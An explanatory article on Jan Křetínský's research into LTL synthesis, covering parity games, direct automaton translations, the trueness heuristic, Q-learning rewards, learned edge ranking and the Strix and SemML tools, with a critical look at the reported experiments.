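# Jan Křetínský on learning-guided LTL synthesis and parity game solving

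## From a logical specification to a game: the problem up to 2018

Jan Křetínský is a computer scientist at Masaryk University in Brno and the Technical University of Munich who works on building controllers automatically from logical specifications. Much of his research concerns one method, which uses automata and two-player games.

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement on a circuit, written in a formal logic, and either finds a circuit that meets it or determines that none exists. Křetínský (2024), in *Learning and Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis via Semantics*, draws the circuit as an empty box that takes in one stream of bits and puts out another. The task is to fill the box. Researchers now call this reactive synthesis, which means automatically building a system that meets its specification whatever inputs the environment sends. A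 system built this way is correct by construction and needs no testing afterwards. But industry has not adopted the technique, as Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*. It has adopted model checking, in which a person designs the system and a program checks it. A large part of the reason is the amount of computation synthesis requires, and the sections below explain why it requires so much.

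### The specification

The usual language for specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about infinite runs. Its basic ingredients are propositions that are true or false at each step, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Four operators add time:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ: φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does hold at some point.
- F φ: φ holds eventually, now or later.
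- G φ: φ holds always, from now on.

The last two are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ for "not F not φ".

The specification G(r ⇒ F g) means that every request r is eventually followed by a grant g. At each step, the environment decides whether to send a request, and the system sees that decision before deciding whether to grant. A controller is therefore a function from the inputs so far to the next output, and it is correct if every infinite run it can produce satisfies the formula.

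A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it against every environment, and deciding this is the realizability problem. The formula G(r ⇒ F g) is realizable because a system that grants at every step satisfies it. If the environment controlled g as well as r, the formula would be unrealizable because the environment could make a request and never grant it. The formula sets no deadline for a grant, so no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, and any method for solving the problem has to reason about infinite runs.

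### From formula to game

The classical approach first translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads a run one step at a time. The current state and the combination of propositions at each step determine the next state. Each state has a number called its priority. The automaton accepts a run if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd.

Two states are enough for G(r ⇒ F g): Idle, with priority 1, and Waiting, with priority 0. From Idle, a request without a grant leads to Waiting, and everything else leads back to Idle. From Waiting, a grant leads to Idle, and any step without one stays in Waiting. If the system answers every request, the run visits Idle infinitely often, so the largest recurring priority is 1. If some request is never granted, the run eventually stays in Waiting forever, and only priority 0 recurs.

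Splitting each step of the automaton in two then turns it into a game. In Idle or Waiting, the environment moves first and picks "request" or "no request". The system then picks "grant" or "no grant" at an intermediate vertex, and the two choices together determine the next automaton state. The resulting game has two environment vertices and four system vertices. Giving the system vertices priority 0 does not change the outcome.

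This is a parity game, a directed graph in which every vertex belongs to one of two players and carries a priority. A token moves along the edges forever from a starting vertex, and the owner of its current vertex always chooses the next edge. The system wins if the largest priority seen infinitely often is odd. (Some authors use the smallest priority instead, or swap odd and even; renumbering the priorities converts one convention into another.) A strategy is a rule that picks one outgoing edge at each of a player's vertices, regardless of how the token got there, and it is winning if the player wins whatever the opponent does. Parity games are "positionally determined" (the term used in *Lasso Games*, 2026), meaning that from each vertex, one player has a winning strategy of this kind.

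If the system never grants, a single request moves the token from Idle to Waiting, where it stays. Only priority 0 then recurs, so the system loses. Suppose instead that the system grants exactly when the token has come from Waiting. If the environment sends a request at every step, the token alternates between Idle and Waiting, and priorities 0 and 1 both recur. The system wins because the larger priority, 1, is odd. No other environment does better, because the token always leaves Waiting at the next step. This winning strategy is already a controller, a machine with one bit of memory that records whether a request is pending. Granting each request immediately also wins but needs no memory, so two correct strategies can yield controllers of different sizes.

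Conditional requirements need larger priorities. The formula GF a ⇒ GF b means that if a occurs infinitely often, then so does b. Every step with b gets priority 3, every step with a but no b gets priority 2, and all other steps get priority 1. If b keeps occurring, the largest recurring priority is 3 and the system wins, however often a occurs. If b stops but a continues, the largest is 2 and the system loses. If both stop, the largest is 1 and the system wins.

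### Solving the game

Strategy improvement is the best-known method for solving parity games and the one that matters most for Křetínský's later work. *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* (Křetínský, Manta and Meggendorfer, 2019) outlines it. The algorithm picks arbitrary strategies for both players and checks whether either is winning. If one is, the algorithm returns it. If not, the algorithm tries to improve a strategy by changing its choices in some vertices, then checks again. When no improvement is possible for a player, that player has no winning strategy.

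In the request game, suppose the algorithm starts from the strategy that never grants. The environment's reply keeps the token in Waiting. Changing the system's choice after Waiting to "grant" lets the token leave, and the new strategy wins, so one repair is enough. A winning initial strategy would have needed no repair. The algorithm reaches the correct result in finite time from any starting strategy, so a bad start only makes it slower. Křetínský and colleagues saw this as an obvious place to save work, provided that someone could supply good starting strategies.

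A strategy in these games can be checked in polynomial time, because once the system's choices are fixed, only the environment still has decisions to make, and an algorithm can quickly find its best reply. The same holds with the players swapped, so a winning strategy for either player is a short proof that this player wins. Deciding the winner is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems whose "yes" answers and "no" answers, respectively, have proofs that are quick to check. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) cites a result by Friedmann that finding a player's winning strategy is essentially as hard as solving a parity game from scratch, even with a promise that the player wins from every vertex.

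On the balance of the literature, it was still open in October 2026 whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. The main advance was *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017), which gave an algorithm that runs in time about n^(log m + 6) for n vertices and m priorities. That grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In November 2025 a preprint, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025), announced a polynomial algorithm, but specialists do not seem to have accepted it. Eleven months later, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) still credited parity games with only quasipolynomial algorithms. It also extended bounds of that kind to several harder games, as did OpenAI's models in work listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The position could change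 quickly, because the theory of linear programming overlaps with that of these games, and in late November 2026 OpenAI announced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

The worst case is rare in practice. Any parity game can be rewritten as a mean-payoff game, in which the players compete over a long-run average cost. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) describes strategy improvement on mean-payoff games as "remarkably efficient in practice" despite an exponential worst case.

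In LTL synthesis, the difficulty starts before the game is solved. The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the time it needs can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula, and no algorithm avoids this on every input. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025), in *SemML*, attribute this to the parity automaton, which can itself be doubly exponential in size. The game can therefore be too large to construct, however fast the solver is.

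### Safra's construction and the way around it

The automaton is so large because the standard construction needs it to be deterministic. Translating an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton causes only a single exponential blow-up. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices works out. For FG a, "from some point on, a always holds", it can guess when that point has come. In a game, the system would have to commit to a guess before the environment had revealed its later inputs, and a wrong guess could make the system lose a game it could otherwise win.

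The standard way to determinize an automaton on finite words is to track the set of all states it might be in. For infinite words that set is not enough, because acceptance depends on whether a single run visits accepting states infinitely often. Shmuel Safra solved this in 1988 by arranging sets of states in trees, but his construction adds a second exponential blow-up and obscures what the states mean. After the further conversion to a parity automaton, each state is a permutation over trees of sets of formulas, which Křetínský and colleagues call extremely hard to decipher.

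Many groups looked for ways to avoid determinization. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar restricted the logic to a fragment, GR(1), for which an equivalent automaton can be represented much more compactly. Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner developed bounded synthesis, and Orna Kupferman, Piterman and Moshe Vardi developed a "Safraless" method. Křetínský, Javier Esparza and colleagues still used deterministic automata but replaced the translation. From 2012 to 2018 they published constructions that translate a formula directly into a deterministic automaton, first for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, and then for all of LTL.

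The idea is to rewrite the formula as the run unfolds. G φ means "φ now, and G φ from the next step", and F φ means "φ now, or F φ from the next step". If the formula is G(r ⇒ F g) and a request arrives without a grant, the rest of the run must satisfy F g ∧ G(r ⇒ F g). Another request leaves this formula unchanged, because it already contains F g. A grant removes F g and leaves the original formula. Only these two formulas occur, and they are the states Waiting and Idle from above. Goals that must be met repeatedly have to be tracked separately, because the remaining formula may never change, but the states keep a readable logical structure.

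Křetínský measures the effect on a conjunction of n promises of the form GF aᵢ ⇒ GF bᵢ, each with its own propositions. The entries are numbers of states:

| n | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton (LTL2BA) | Deterministic Rabin automaton, by determinization (ltl2dstar) | Deterministic Rabin automaton, direct (Rabinizer) | Transition-based generalized Rabin automaton, direct (Rabinizer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
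| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | more than 10,000 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | more than 1,000,000 | 462 | 1 |

For n = 3, determinization turned 40 states into more than a million, while the first Rabinizer produced 462. These figures are directly comparable because both tools output deterministic Rabin automata, which accept a run if, for some pair of state sets, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Rabinizer 3's single state is not directly comparable, because its automaton puts the acceptance condition on transitions instead of states and allows a richer condition. Each of the three promises can be kept in two ways, with aᵢ eventually stopping or bᵢ recurring forever, and the condition can list all eight combinations. This moves the complexity from the states into the condition. Converting the automaton to a parity game moves some of it back into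 the states, because the conversion has to track the order in which events last happened. The formula also suits the method unusually well, so the table shows how bad the old route could get more than it shows a typical saving.

### Which edge first?

The field measures typical savings on SYNTCOMP, an annual competition of reactive synthesis tools founded in 2014, whose name also covers its benchmark library. Its LTL tracks pose two tasks, deciding realizability and producing the controller. Under the rules for 2018 to 2021, as Jacobs and colleagues describe them, a tool has one hour per benchmark, a wrong answer disqualifies it, and the organizers run a model checker on the controllers. A separate ranking rewards small circuits. The doubly exponential blow-up also occurs in practice. When the organizers added a track for ready-made parity automata in 2020, they could translate few of their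 LTL benchmarks, and the ones they could translate gave small automata.

The direct translations made the old automata-based approach competitive again, partly because they can also produce the automaton one state at a time. A tool can then explore the game on the fly, building it piece by piece and stopping once the explored part decides the winner. Strix, which won the LTL tracks from 2018 to 2023, works this way.

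The saving can be large because an algorithm proving that the system wins must follow every move of the environment but only one good move at each system vertex. A specification with ten output propositions can give the system up to 1,024 moves at a single vertex. An algorithm that picks good moves needs to explore only a small part of an enormous game, while one that picks bad moves explores parts that prove nothing, perhaps until it runs out of memory.

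The graph itself offers little help in choosing an edge. Before the algorithm has explored what lies behind two edges, it can compare only the priorities of their endpoints, and one good priority is little evidence of what will recur forever. Game solvers usually handle such questions with attractors, the sets of vertices from which a player can force the token to a given target, but computing them requires the whole graph, which on-the-fly exploration is meant to avoid building. Meanwhile, the direct translations were attaching LTL formulas to every state that described what was still to be achieved there, but for years nobody used them to choose an edge.

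## The 2019 paper: reading the formulas in the game

As far as they knew, Křetínský and colleagues were the first to use the formulas attached to a game's vertices, in 2019. They call these formulas the game's semantic labelling. They used the labels to choose a starting strategy for strategy improvement and to reward a learning algorithm. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) still describe exploiting the labels as the foundational idea of their synthesis tool.

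### What a label contains

A label consists of a master formula and, for most specifications, one or more monitors. The master formula is what the rest of the run must satisfy. It comes from the step-by-step rewriting described above, which Esparza and Křetínský (2014) worked out for all of LTL in *From LTL to Deterministic Automata*. One of their examples is (¬a ∧ X a) ∨ XXG a. If a holds at the first step, the left alternative can no longer hold and XG a remains. If a is false at the first step and true at the second, the left alternative is satisfied and the master formula becomes "true".

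Esparza and Křetínský proved that a run satisfies the original formula if and only if the rest of the run satisfies the rewritten formula. The system has therefore won once the token reaches a vertex labelled "true", and lost once it reaches one labelled "false".

Some specifications need only a master formula. A run that violates a safety specification, such as "never grant two clients at once", does so at a definite moment, so the system only has to keep the master formula from becoming "false". A run that fulfils a co-safety specification, such as F g, also does so at a definite moment, so the system has to make the master formula "true". But no finite part of a run settles FG a, and its master formula never changes. According to the documentation of Owl, the group's program library for these translations, the master formula tracks what the run so far has definitely satisfied or violated,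 and the monitors check the long-run behaviour.

The formula GF(a ∧ X b) means "infinitely often, a is followed by b at the next step". If the system controls both propositions, the master formula is GF(a ∧ X b) at every vertex. The single monitor starts with the sub-goal a ∧ X b. If the system plays a, the sub-goal becomes b, and playing b at the next step completes it. Playing a is therefore progress that shows up in the monitor but not in the master formula. In a 2024 talk, Křetínský used the variant ¬a ∨ GF(a ∧ X b), where the first move also changes the master formula. It becomes "true" immediately if the system leaves a out, and GF(a ∧ X b) if the system plays a.

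The monitors also produce the game's priorities. Each monitor tracks one sub-formula that must hold infinitely often or may fail only finitely often, and the monitors are ranked, with rank 1 the lowest. A monitor at rank k emits the good priority 2k − 1 when it succeeds. When it fails, it emits the bad priority 2k and drops to the lowest rank. The largest number emitted at a step is the priority of that step. This numbering is translated to the convention used here from *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017), where the smallest priority decides and even priorities are good.

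A simplified version of FG a ∨ FG b, a formula from the same work, shows why the ranking is useful. One monitor tracks G a and starts at rank 2, and another tracks G b and starts at rank 1. If b always holds and a keeps failing, the first failure of a emits 4 and drops its monitor to rank 1, which lifts the monitor for b to rank 2. From then on, b emits 3 at every step and the failures of a emit only 2. The largest recurring priority is 3, so the system correctly wins. If a and b instead fail alternately, the monitor at rank 2 is always the next to fail, so priority 4 recurs and the system loses.

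### Trueness

To choose between edges, an algorithm needs to turn labels into numbers. Křetínský and colleagues did this with a deliberately crude measure they call trueness. It treats a formula as purely propositional, with each outermost temporal part as a fresh variable, and takes the share of truth assignments that satisfy it:

t(φ) = satisfying assignments / all assignments

The value ranges from 0, for "false", to 1, for "true". A program can compute it almost instantly, even for formulas with several hundred symbols, by storing them as binary decision diagrams, which represent propositional formulas compactly.

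An example based on one in Křetínský's talk is

(a ∧ F b) ∨ (¬a ∧ F c ∧ G(r → F g)).

There are four variables: a, F b, F c and G(r → F g). Of the 16 assignments, four satisfy the left alternative and two satisfy the right one, so the trueness is 6/16, or 3/8. If the system plays a and nothing else relevant happens at that step, F b remains, with trueness 1/2. If it plays ¬a, F c ∧ G(r → F g) remains, with trueness 1/4. Playing a therefore gives the higher trueness, and it leaves one goal to meet instead of two. In general, the system should pick the edge whose successor has the highest trueness, and the environment should pick the one whose successor has the lowest. Křetínský and colleagues call such choices trueness-optimal.

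The measure can miss contradictions. The formula G a ∧ G ¬a requires a to be always true and always false, yet its trueness is 1/4, because the measure treats G a and G ¬a as unrelated variables. The translation handles this case by unfolding G a into a ∧ G a, F a into a ∨ F a, and a U b into b ∨ (a ∧ (a U b)). The formula becomes a ∧ G a ∧ ¬a ∧ G ¬a, which contains both a and ¬a and so has trueness 0. Unfolding also distinguishes F b from G b, which would otherwise both score 1/2. F b now scores 3/4 and G b scores 1/4, which is sensible because making b true once is easier than keeping it true forever.

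But unfolding exposes only contradictions visible at the current step. For example, no run satisfies GF a ∧ FG ¬a, which requires a to occur infinitely often and also to stop, yet the completely unfolded formula still has a trueness of 7/32.

Trueness also ignores which player controls each variable. Suppose the environment controls b and r in the four-variable example, while the system controls a, c and g. Playing a then loses, because the environment can keep b false forever, whereas playing ¬a wins, because the system can make c true and answer every request. Trueness still recommends a. Křetínský lists this among the measure's omissions, along with the temporal structure and the sub-goals. In *Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis by Semantic Learning* (2023), Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues called trueness "myopic" and compared it to counting the pieces on a chessboard, which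 prevents obvious blunders but does not reveal that a piece will be lost three moves from now.

### A better start for strategy improvement

The simplest use of trueness is to start strategy improvement from trueness-optimal strategies instead of random ones. A bad start slows the algorithm but does not make its result wrong. In safety and co-safety games, the master formula is the whole label, and the method applies directly. In other games, the master formula often cannot distinguish between edges, as with GF(a ∧ X b). When Křetínský and colleagues tested the starting strategies, they therefore broke ties by the progress of the monitors, so the results do not measure the master formula alone.

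### Q-learning with two opponents

They also tried replacing strategy improvement altogether with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program keeps a value Q for each edge and plays through the game again and again, mostly following the best values but sometimes trying other edges. After a move from v to u, it updates the value of that edge:

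Q(v, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(v, u) + α · (R(v, u) + Q(u))

Here R is the reward for the move, Q(u) is the value of the next vertex, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old value.

Q-learning normally has a single agent that maximizes its reward. A parity game has two opposed players, so the program picks the highest-valued edge at the system's vertices and the lowest-valued edge at the environment's vertices. Values run from −1, a presumed loss for the system, to +1, a presumed win. A round ends when the token returns to a vertex it has already visited, because the priorities on that loop determine who would win if the players repeated it forever.

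Křetínský and colleagues compared three reward schemes, each including the rewards of the one before. The simplest gives +1 if the loop is winning for the system and −1 if it is losing. All values start at 0, and the program learns nothing until a loop closes.

The priority scheme adds a reward at every step, positive for odd priorities and negative for even ones. The rewards have to preserve the rule that one large priority outweighs any number of smaller ones. Let p₀ < p₁ < … be the priorities in the game, and f(p) the number of vertices with priority p. The scaled priorities sᵢ and the rewards rᵢ are:

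s₀ = p₀ and sᵢ = 2 · f(pᵢ₋₁) · sᵢ₋₁ + 1

rᵢ = (−1)^(pᵢ + 1) · sᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ sⱼ · f(pⱼ))

If a game has two vertices of priority 1, three of priority 2 and one of priority 3, the scaled priorities are 1, then 2 · 2 · 1 + 1 = 5, then 2 · 3 · 5 + 1 = 31. The denominator is 1 + 2 · 1 + 3 · 5 + 1 · 31 = 49, so the rewards are 1/49, −5/49 and 31/49. Visiting all three vertices of priority 2 gives a total reward of −15/49, which one visit to the vertex of priority 3 more than offsets.

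The formula counts vertices in the whole game, so a tool that builds the game piece by piece could not use it unchanged. The rewards also shrink quickly as games grow. With 1,000 vertices at each of the priorities 1, 2 and 3, the reward for priority 3 is about 0.001 and the reward for priority 1 is less than a billionth. This may partly explain why the priorities improved Q-learning only slightly.

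The semantic scheme adds the labels. Each edge starts with a value based on the trueness of the master formula at its successor, so the program has a preference before it has played a single round. It also receives a reward when monitors move closer to success. For an edge from u to v, let mₑ be the highest-ranked monitor that fails or succeeds on that edge, or −1 if there is none, and let L(v)ₘ be the formulas that monitor m tracks at v. Then:

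progress = max over m > mₑ of [ min over φ in L(v)ₘ of t(φ) − min over φ in L(u)ₘ of t(φ) ]

The definition takes the minimum over a monitor's formulas because the monitor has to fulfil all of them. Taking the maximum over monitors encourages the program to finish one monitor instead of advancing all of them slightly. Monitors below mₑ do not count, because the priority that mₑ emits overrules theirs. In the GF(a ∧ X b) example, playing a changes the monitor's formula from a ∧ X b, with trueness 1/4, to b, with trueness 1/2, so the progress is 1/4. Not playing a gives no progress. Křetínský and colleagues chose this definition as the best of several they had written by hand, and they stress that showing the labels are useful at all mattered more to them than the details.

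### The experiments

They generated 100 random formulas in each of three classes: pure safety or co-safety formulas, formulas close to one of those ("near"), and unrestricted formulas ("parity"). The near class is meant to imitate real specifications, which often consist mostly of safety requirements. They also took specifications from SYNTCOMP 2017. In both cases they kept only games with at most 10,000 vertices. They ran each algorithm five times on each game, on a laptop, with a 60-second limit per run.

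Since their programs were prototypes, they counted steps instead of measuring time. For Q-learning, a step is one visit to a vertex. For strategy improvement, the count is the number of iterations multiplied by the size of the game.

The starting strategies did well. On the random formulas, the semantic start won 65 percent of safety and co-safety games, 67 percent of near games and 56 percent of parity games without any improvement. Random starts won 32, 11 and 10 percent. (The group repeated this test in 2023, using only games that the system can win.)

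That advantage hardly reduced the work of strategy improvement, as the average steps show:

| Games | Q-learning, win or loss | Q-learning, priorities | Q-learning, semantic | Strategy improvement, random start | Strategy improvement, semantic start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, (co-)safety | 2,177 | 1,993 | 103 | 1,094 | 1,060 |
| Random, near | 2,243 | 1,922 | 151 | 682 | 673 |
| Random, parity | 2,869 | 2,141 | 174 | 1,294 | 1,157 |
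| SYNTCOMP, all | 3,142 | 2,664 | 1,004 | 631 | 531 |
| SYNTCOMP, unrealizable | 1,141 | 1,223 | 101 | 951 | 762 |
| SYNTCOMP, ltl2dpa | 4,909 | 3,490 | 3,944 | 561 | 552 |

The semantic start saved between 1 and 11 percent of the steps on random formulas and 16 percent on SYNTCOMP. Křetínský and colleagues explain that their strategy improvement runs until it has decided every vertex, including those that play from the starting vertex may never reach. An implementation that stopped once it had decided the starting vertex might benefit much more, but they did not test one.

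The semantic start also led to smaller solutions on SYNTCOMP. Under the winning strategy, the token could reach an average of 14 percent of the game's vertices, compared with 26 percent for random starts. On random formulas there was practically no difference. Smaller solutions are valuable because a controller has to store a decision for each reachable vertex.

Semantic Q-learning took far fewer steps than strategy improvement on random formulas (174 against 1,294 in the parity class), but more on SYNTCOMP (1,004 against 631). Comparing step counts favours Q-learning in two ways. Q-learning stops as soon as its strategy wins from the starting vertex, while strategy improvement continues, and the count leaves out the repeated checks that tell Q-learning when to stop. The comparison also favours strategy improvement in one way, because each of its steps takes more computation than a step of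 Q-learning.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The main weakness is that the averages leave out every run that reached the time limit. Křetínský and colleagues justify this by saying that timeouts were "usually less than 5%" of runs. On SYNTCOMP, however, their appendix shows that strategy improvement timed out in 10 percent of runs with the semantic start and 4 percent with a random start. On unrealizable specifications, the figures are 25 and 12 percent.

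This could account for the whole saving in steps. By a rough calculation from the geometric averages, the semantic start would have had no advantage over a random one if the extra 6 percent of runs had needed about 8,400 steps each. A game with 5,000 vertices exceeds 8,400 steps in its second iteration. The evidence for smaller solutions is stronger. In the amba family, 13 specifications of a controller for a shared bus, neither version of strategy improvement ever timed out, and the average solution fell from 73 to 46 percent of the game. In the ltl2dpa family, where at most 2 percent of runs timed out, it fell from 36 to 18 percent. In the lily family, which also had no timeouts, it rose from 21 to 27 percent.

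The number of SYNTCOMP games is also uncertain: it is 195 in the text and 206 in the results table. The competition's LTL track had 244 problems, according to Jacobs, Basset and colleagues (2017), in *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)*, so the size limit appears to have removed some of the largest games, where guidance would matter most.

Křetínský and colleagues doubted their good results on unrealizable specifications. In theory, swapping the players turns an unrealizable case into a realizable one, so neither kind should be easier. They suspected that people usually make unrealizable benchmarks by adding a small, local fault to a realizable specification, which a heuristic can find quickly. In the competition report, which supports this suspicion, Jacobs and colleagues describe a new set of benchmarks made this way from six existing families, for example by requiring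 an arbiter to serve several requests within a deadline that mutual exclusion makes impossible.

The 53 unrealizable cases also lower Q-learning's overall average. With those cases removed from the published averages, semantic Q-learning takes roughly 2,200 steps on the realizable specifications, against about 550 for strategy improvement. That is about four times as many, whereas the overall averages in the table, 1,004 and 631, differ by a factor of about 1.6.

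In the ltl2dpa family, whose specifications describe automata to be built from LTL formulas, the semantic rewards even did slightly worse than the priorities alone. Křetínský and colleagues attribute this to unusually intricate temporal patterns and suggest that finer rewards might help. By 2023 the group had concluded from these experiments that Q-learning scales poorly to large real-world formulas and focused on starting strategies instead.

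Křetínský and colleagues proposed using the labels on a partly built game, since a tool that followed trueness-optimal edges from the start might find a solution after constructing only a small fraction of the game. None of the experiments tested this, but later versions of Strix do use trueness to choose what to explore, as Křetínský and colleagues reported in 2023. The Q-learning program used rewards that people had designed and began each game from scratch. Křetínský and colleagues listed reusing experience from games it had already solved as future work.

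## Learning from solved games: 2023 to 2025

Křetínský and colleagues took up that suggestion in 2023, in *Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis by Semantic Learning*. They found that trueness, which the 2019 method used, ignores time. It scores X b and XXXX b alike, although the first goal is due at the next step and the second in four steps. They also considered the method's hand-designed rewards less principled than a rule found by optimization. To address both problems, they trained a model on solved games to judge which of two edges is better.

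### Defining a good edge

Such a model needs examples of good and bad edges. The group first took them from strategy improvement, counting an edge as good if the resulting winning strategy used it. These examples were unreliable because a game can have several winning strategies that cannot be combined.

Suppose the system owns two vertices, A and B. Each has one edge to a vertex labelled "true" and one edge to the other. Moving from A to B is part of a winning strategy if the system then moves from B to "true", and the same holds the other way round. But if the system always moves from A to B and from B to A, the token goes back and forth forever, and the system loses if the priorities on that loop favour the environment. A solver therefore marks at most one of the two edges as winning, and which one depends on how the solver is implemented. A model trained on the solver's output would learn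 to reproduce these implementation-dependent choices.

Winning edges also differ in quality. One may lead to "true" in two steps, while another leads into a large region where the system must make many more correct decisions to win.

Křetínský and colleagues therefore scored edges with a game tree, which contains every way the play can continue until the token returns to a vertex it has already visited. A branch is worth 1 if the system wins on it and 0 if it loses. The program works backwards from the ends of the branches, taking the best value where the system moves and the worst where the environment moves. It also shrinks the value at each step, so that quick wins count for more. For a system position s with possible next positions s′:

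val(s) = β · max val(s′), with 0 < β < 1

For example, with β = 0.9, the edge from A to "true" scores 1 and the edge from A to B scores 0.9, because the system still needs one more move from B. The edge from B to A also scores 0.9. The two edges that caused trouble for the solver now have the same score, between those for a loss and an immediate win.

The full tree is exponentially larger than the game, so the program only estimates the values. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, building the tree to a fixed depth, such as seven moves, and then playing out the rest many times with randomized moves. An ordinary solver works out beforehand which vertices the environment can win from, and a play that reaches one counts as lost for the system. From other vertices, the environment delays as long as it can. The system takes any edge to "true" and avoids edges to "false", but otherwise moves at random.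 This makes the estimates too low. The bias is deliberate, because it is hard to go wrong from a vertex where even a nearly random player often wins.

### Ranking edges in pairs

A strategy needs only the best edge at each vertex, so the model can compare pairs of edges instead of predicting these values. Křetínský and colleagues used support vector machines, which learn a boundary as far as possible from both of two classes of examples. The distance of a new example from the boundary serves as a measure of confidence.

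Pairwise comparisons can contradict each other. Suppose the model places edge 1 above edge 2 with confidence 2, edge 2 above edge 3 with confidence 1, and edge 3 above edge 1 with confidence 0.5. No ranking agrees with all three. For each edge, the program adds the confidences in its favor and subtracts those against it. This gives 1.5 for edge 1, −1 for edge 2 and −0.5 for edge 3, so it picks edge 1.

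The model's input for each edge is a list of numbers, called features. The group designed more than 200, and automatic selection kept 30 to 40 for each type of vertex. Several make up for weaknesses of trueness. One estimates how much influence the system's own propositions have on a formula, which makes F b less attractive if the environment controls b. Another checks whether some assignment, repeated forever, would satisfy the formula. For GF a ∧ FG ¬a, the contradiction that trueness misses, no such assignment exists because the formula reduces to a ∧ ¬a. The lack of such an assignment suggests that a formula is unsatisfiable but doesn't prove it. GF a ∧ GF ¬a also reduces to a ∧ ¬a, yet a run that alternates between a and ¬a satisfies it.

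For training and testing, the group used 405 SYNTCOMP formulas and 514 variants made by randomly replacing temporal operators. They trained on 60 percent of these and set aside 20 percent for the final test. They also tested the model on random formulas of the three classes from 2019. This time they kept only games that the system can win, since no edge is worth recommending in a lost game. The table shows how often each guess was a winning strategy without any repair:

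| Realizable games | Random choice | Trueness | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, (co-)safety | 7% | 100% | 99% |
| Random, near | 2% | 85% | 95% |
| Random, parity | 5% | 66% | 88% |
| SYNTCOMP and variants | 3% | 44% | 85% |

Learning made no difference where the master formula is the whole label, and it helped most on the 123 SYNTCOMP games. When neither the learned guess nor the trueness-based guess won a SYNTCOMP game, a solver had to change on average 16 percent of the learned choices and 29 percent of the trueness-based ones.

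The 85 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated, because SYNTCOMP consists mainly of families whose members differ only in a parameter, so some test formulas probably closely resembled training formulas. The figure also doesn't measure how much work a better guess saves. In 2019, much better starting strategies had hardly reduced the number of steps in strategy improvement. Křetínský and colleagues did not count iterations in the 2023 experiments, which they considered too crude a measure, since a single iteration can repair every choice in a game at once.

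### How Strix explores

The larger saving was to come from building less of the game, so the group turned to Strix. Luttenberger, Meyer and Sickert (2019) describe how it works in *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games*. Strix keeps a boundary of vertices it has found but not yet expanded. It expands some of them, then tries to solve the part of the game built so far, once for each player, counting the boundary as lost for that player. If either player still wins, the search ends. Otherwise, Strix expands more of the boundary and continues from the strategies it already has.

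Their example is an arbiter that must eventually answer requests from two clients but may never grant both at once. After the first expansion, the boundary contains vertices where one client is waiting and a vertex where both are. Strix expands only those with one client waiting. That is enough for the system to win, because it can always grant one client and let the other wait.

The first version of Strix expanded the vertices nearest the start. The 2019 version can instead use each boundary vertex's label to compute a score, a variant of trueness, and keep all boundary vertices in one queue ordered by score. It takes vertices from both ends of the queue at once, because high scores are promising for the system and low scores for the environment, and it is not known in advance which player can win.

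In 2023 Křetínský and colleagues put their model inside Strix and ran it on 188 SYNTCOMP formulas not used for training. The model was a poor fit for Strix, which requires scores that are comparable across the whole game, whereas the model only compares edges that leave the same vertex. As a compromise, the group multiplied the model's score by trueness. Strix also scores automaton transitions, each of which combines an environment move with a system move, so the program had to reconstruct the separate moves and run the model several times for every transition. Excluding the time spent on the model's advice, the guided version was significantly faster on practically all formulas. The group still called the results favourable with that time included, but the advice clearly took too long to compute.

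### SemML's exploration loop

In 2025 Křetínský and colleagues presented SemML, a tool designed around local advice. They argued that Strix's single queue has a weakness besides its reliance on trueness. Strix may fail to find a winning strategy only because it has not expanded one successor of an important vertex. In the next round it may skip that successor again because vertices elsewhere have more extreme scores.

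SemML follows one line of play at a time. From the system's point of view, the loop has four steps:

1. Take a vertex from the list of those still to be explored. If the environment moves there, add all successors to the list. If the system moves, add only the successor that the model ranks highest.
2. Continue until the partial game is closed, meaning that every known environment vertex has all its successors and every known system vertex has at least one.
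3. Try to solve the closed game. If the system wins, stop.
4. If not, at least one of the system's choices was wrong. Among the system vertices with unexplored edges, pick some with the highest trueness, add the next-best edge at each, and return to step 1.

SemML runs the same loop for the environment and switches between the two searches. It normally switches after each attempt to solve the game, but it also switches when it has explored many vertices without closing the game, since a bad edge can lead it into a region that takes very long to explore. When SemML finds that one player wins from some vertices, it treats them as lost in the other player's search. In the worst case it builds the whole game, so it always finds the winner eventually.

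The group also made improvements unrelated to guidance. The most effective may be merging system vertices that offer identical moves, which shrank some games by up to two orders of magnitude. For one benchmark, Strix's game has more than 19 million states, while SemML's has 60,000.

### Why the models are tiny

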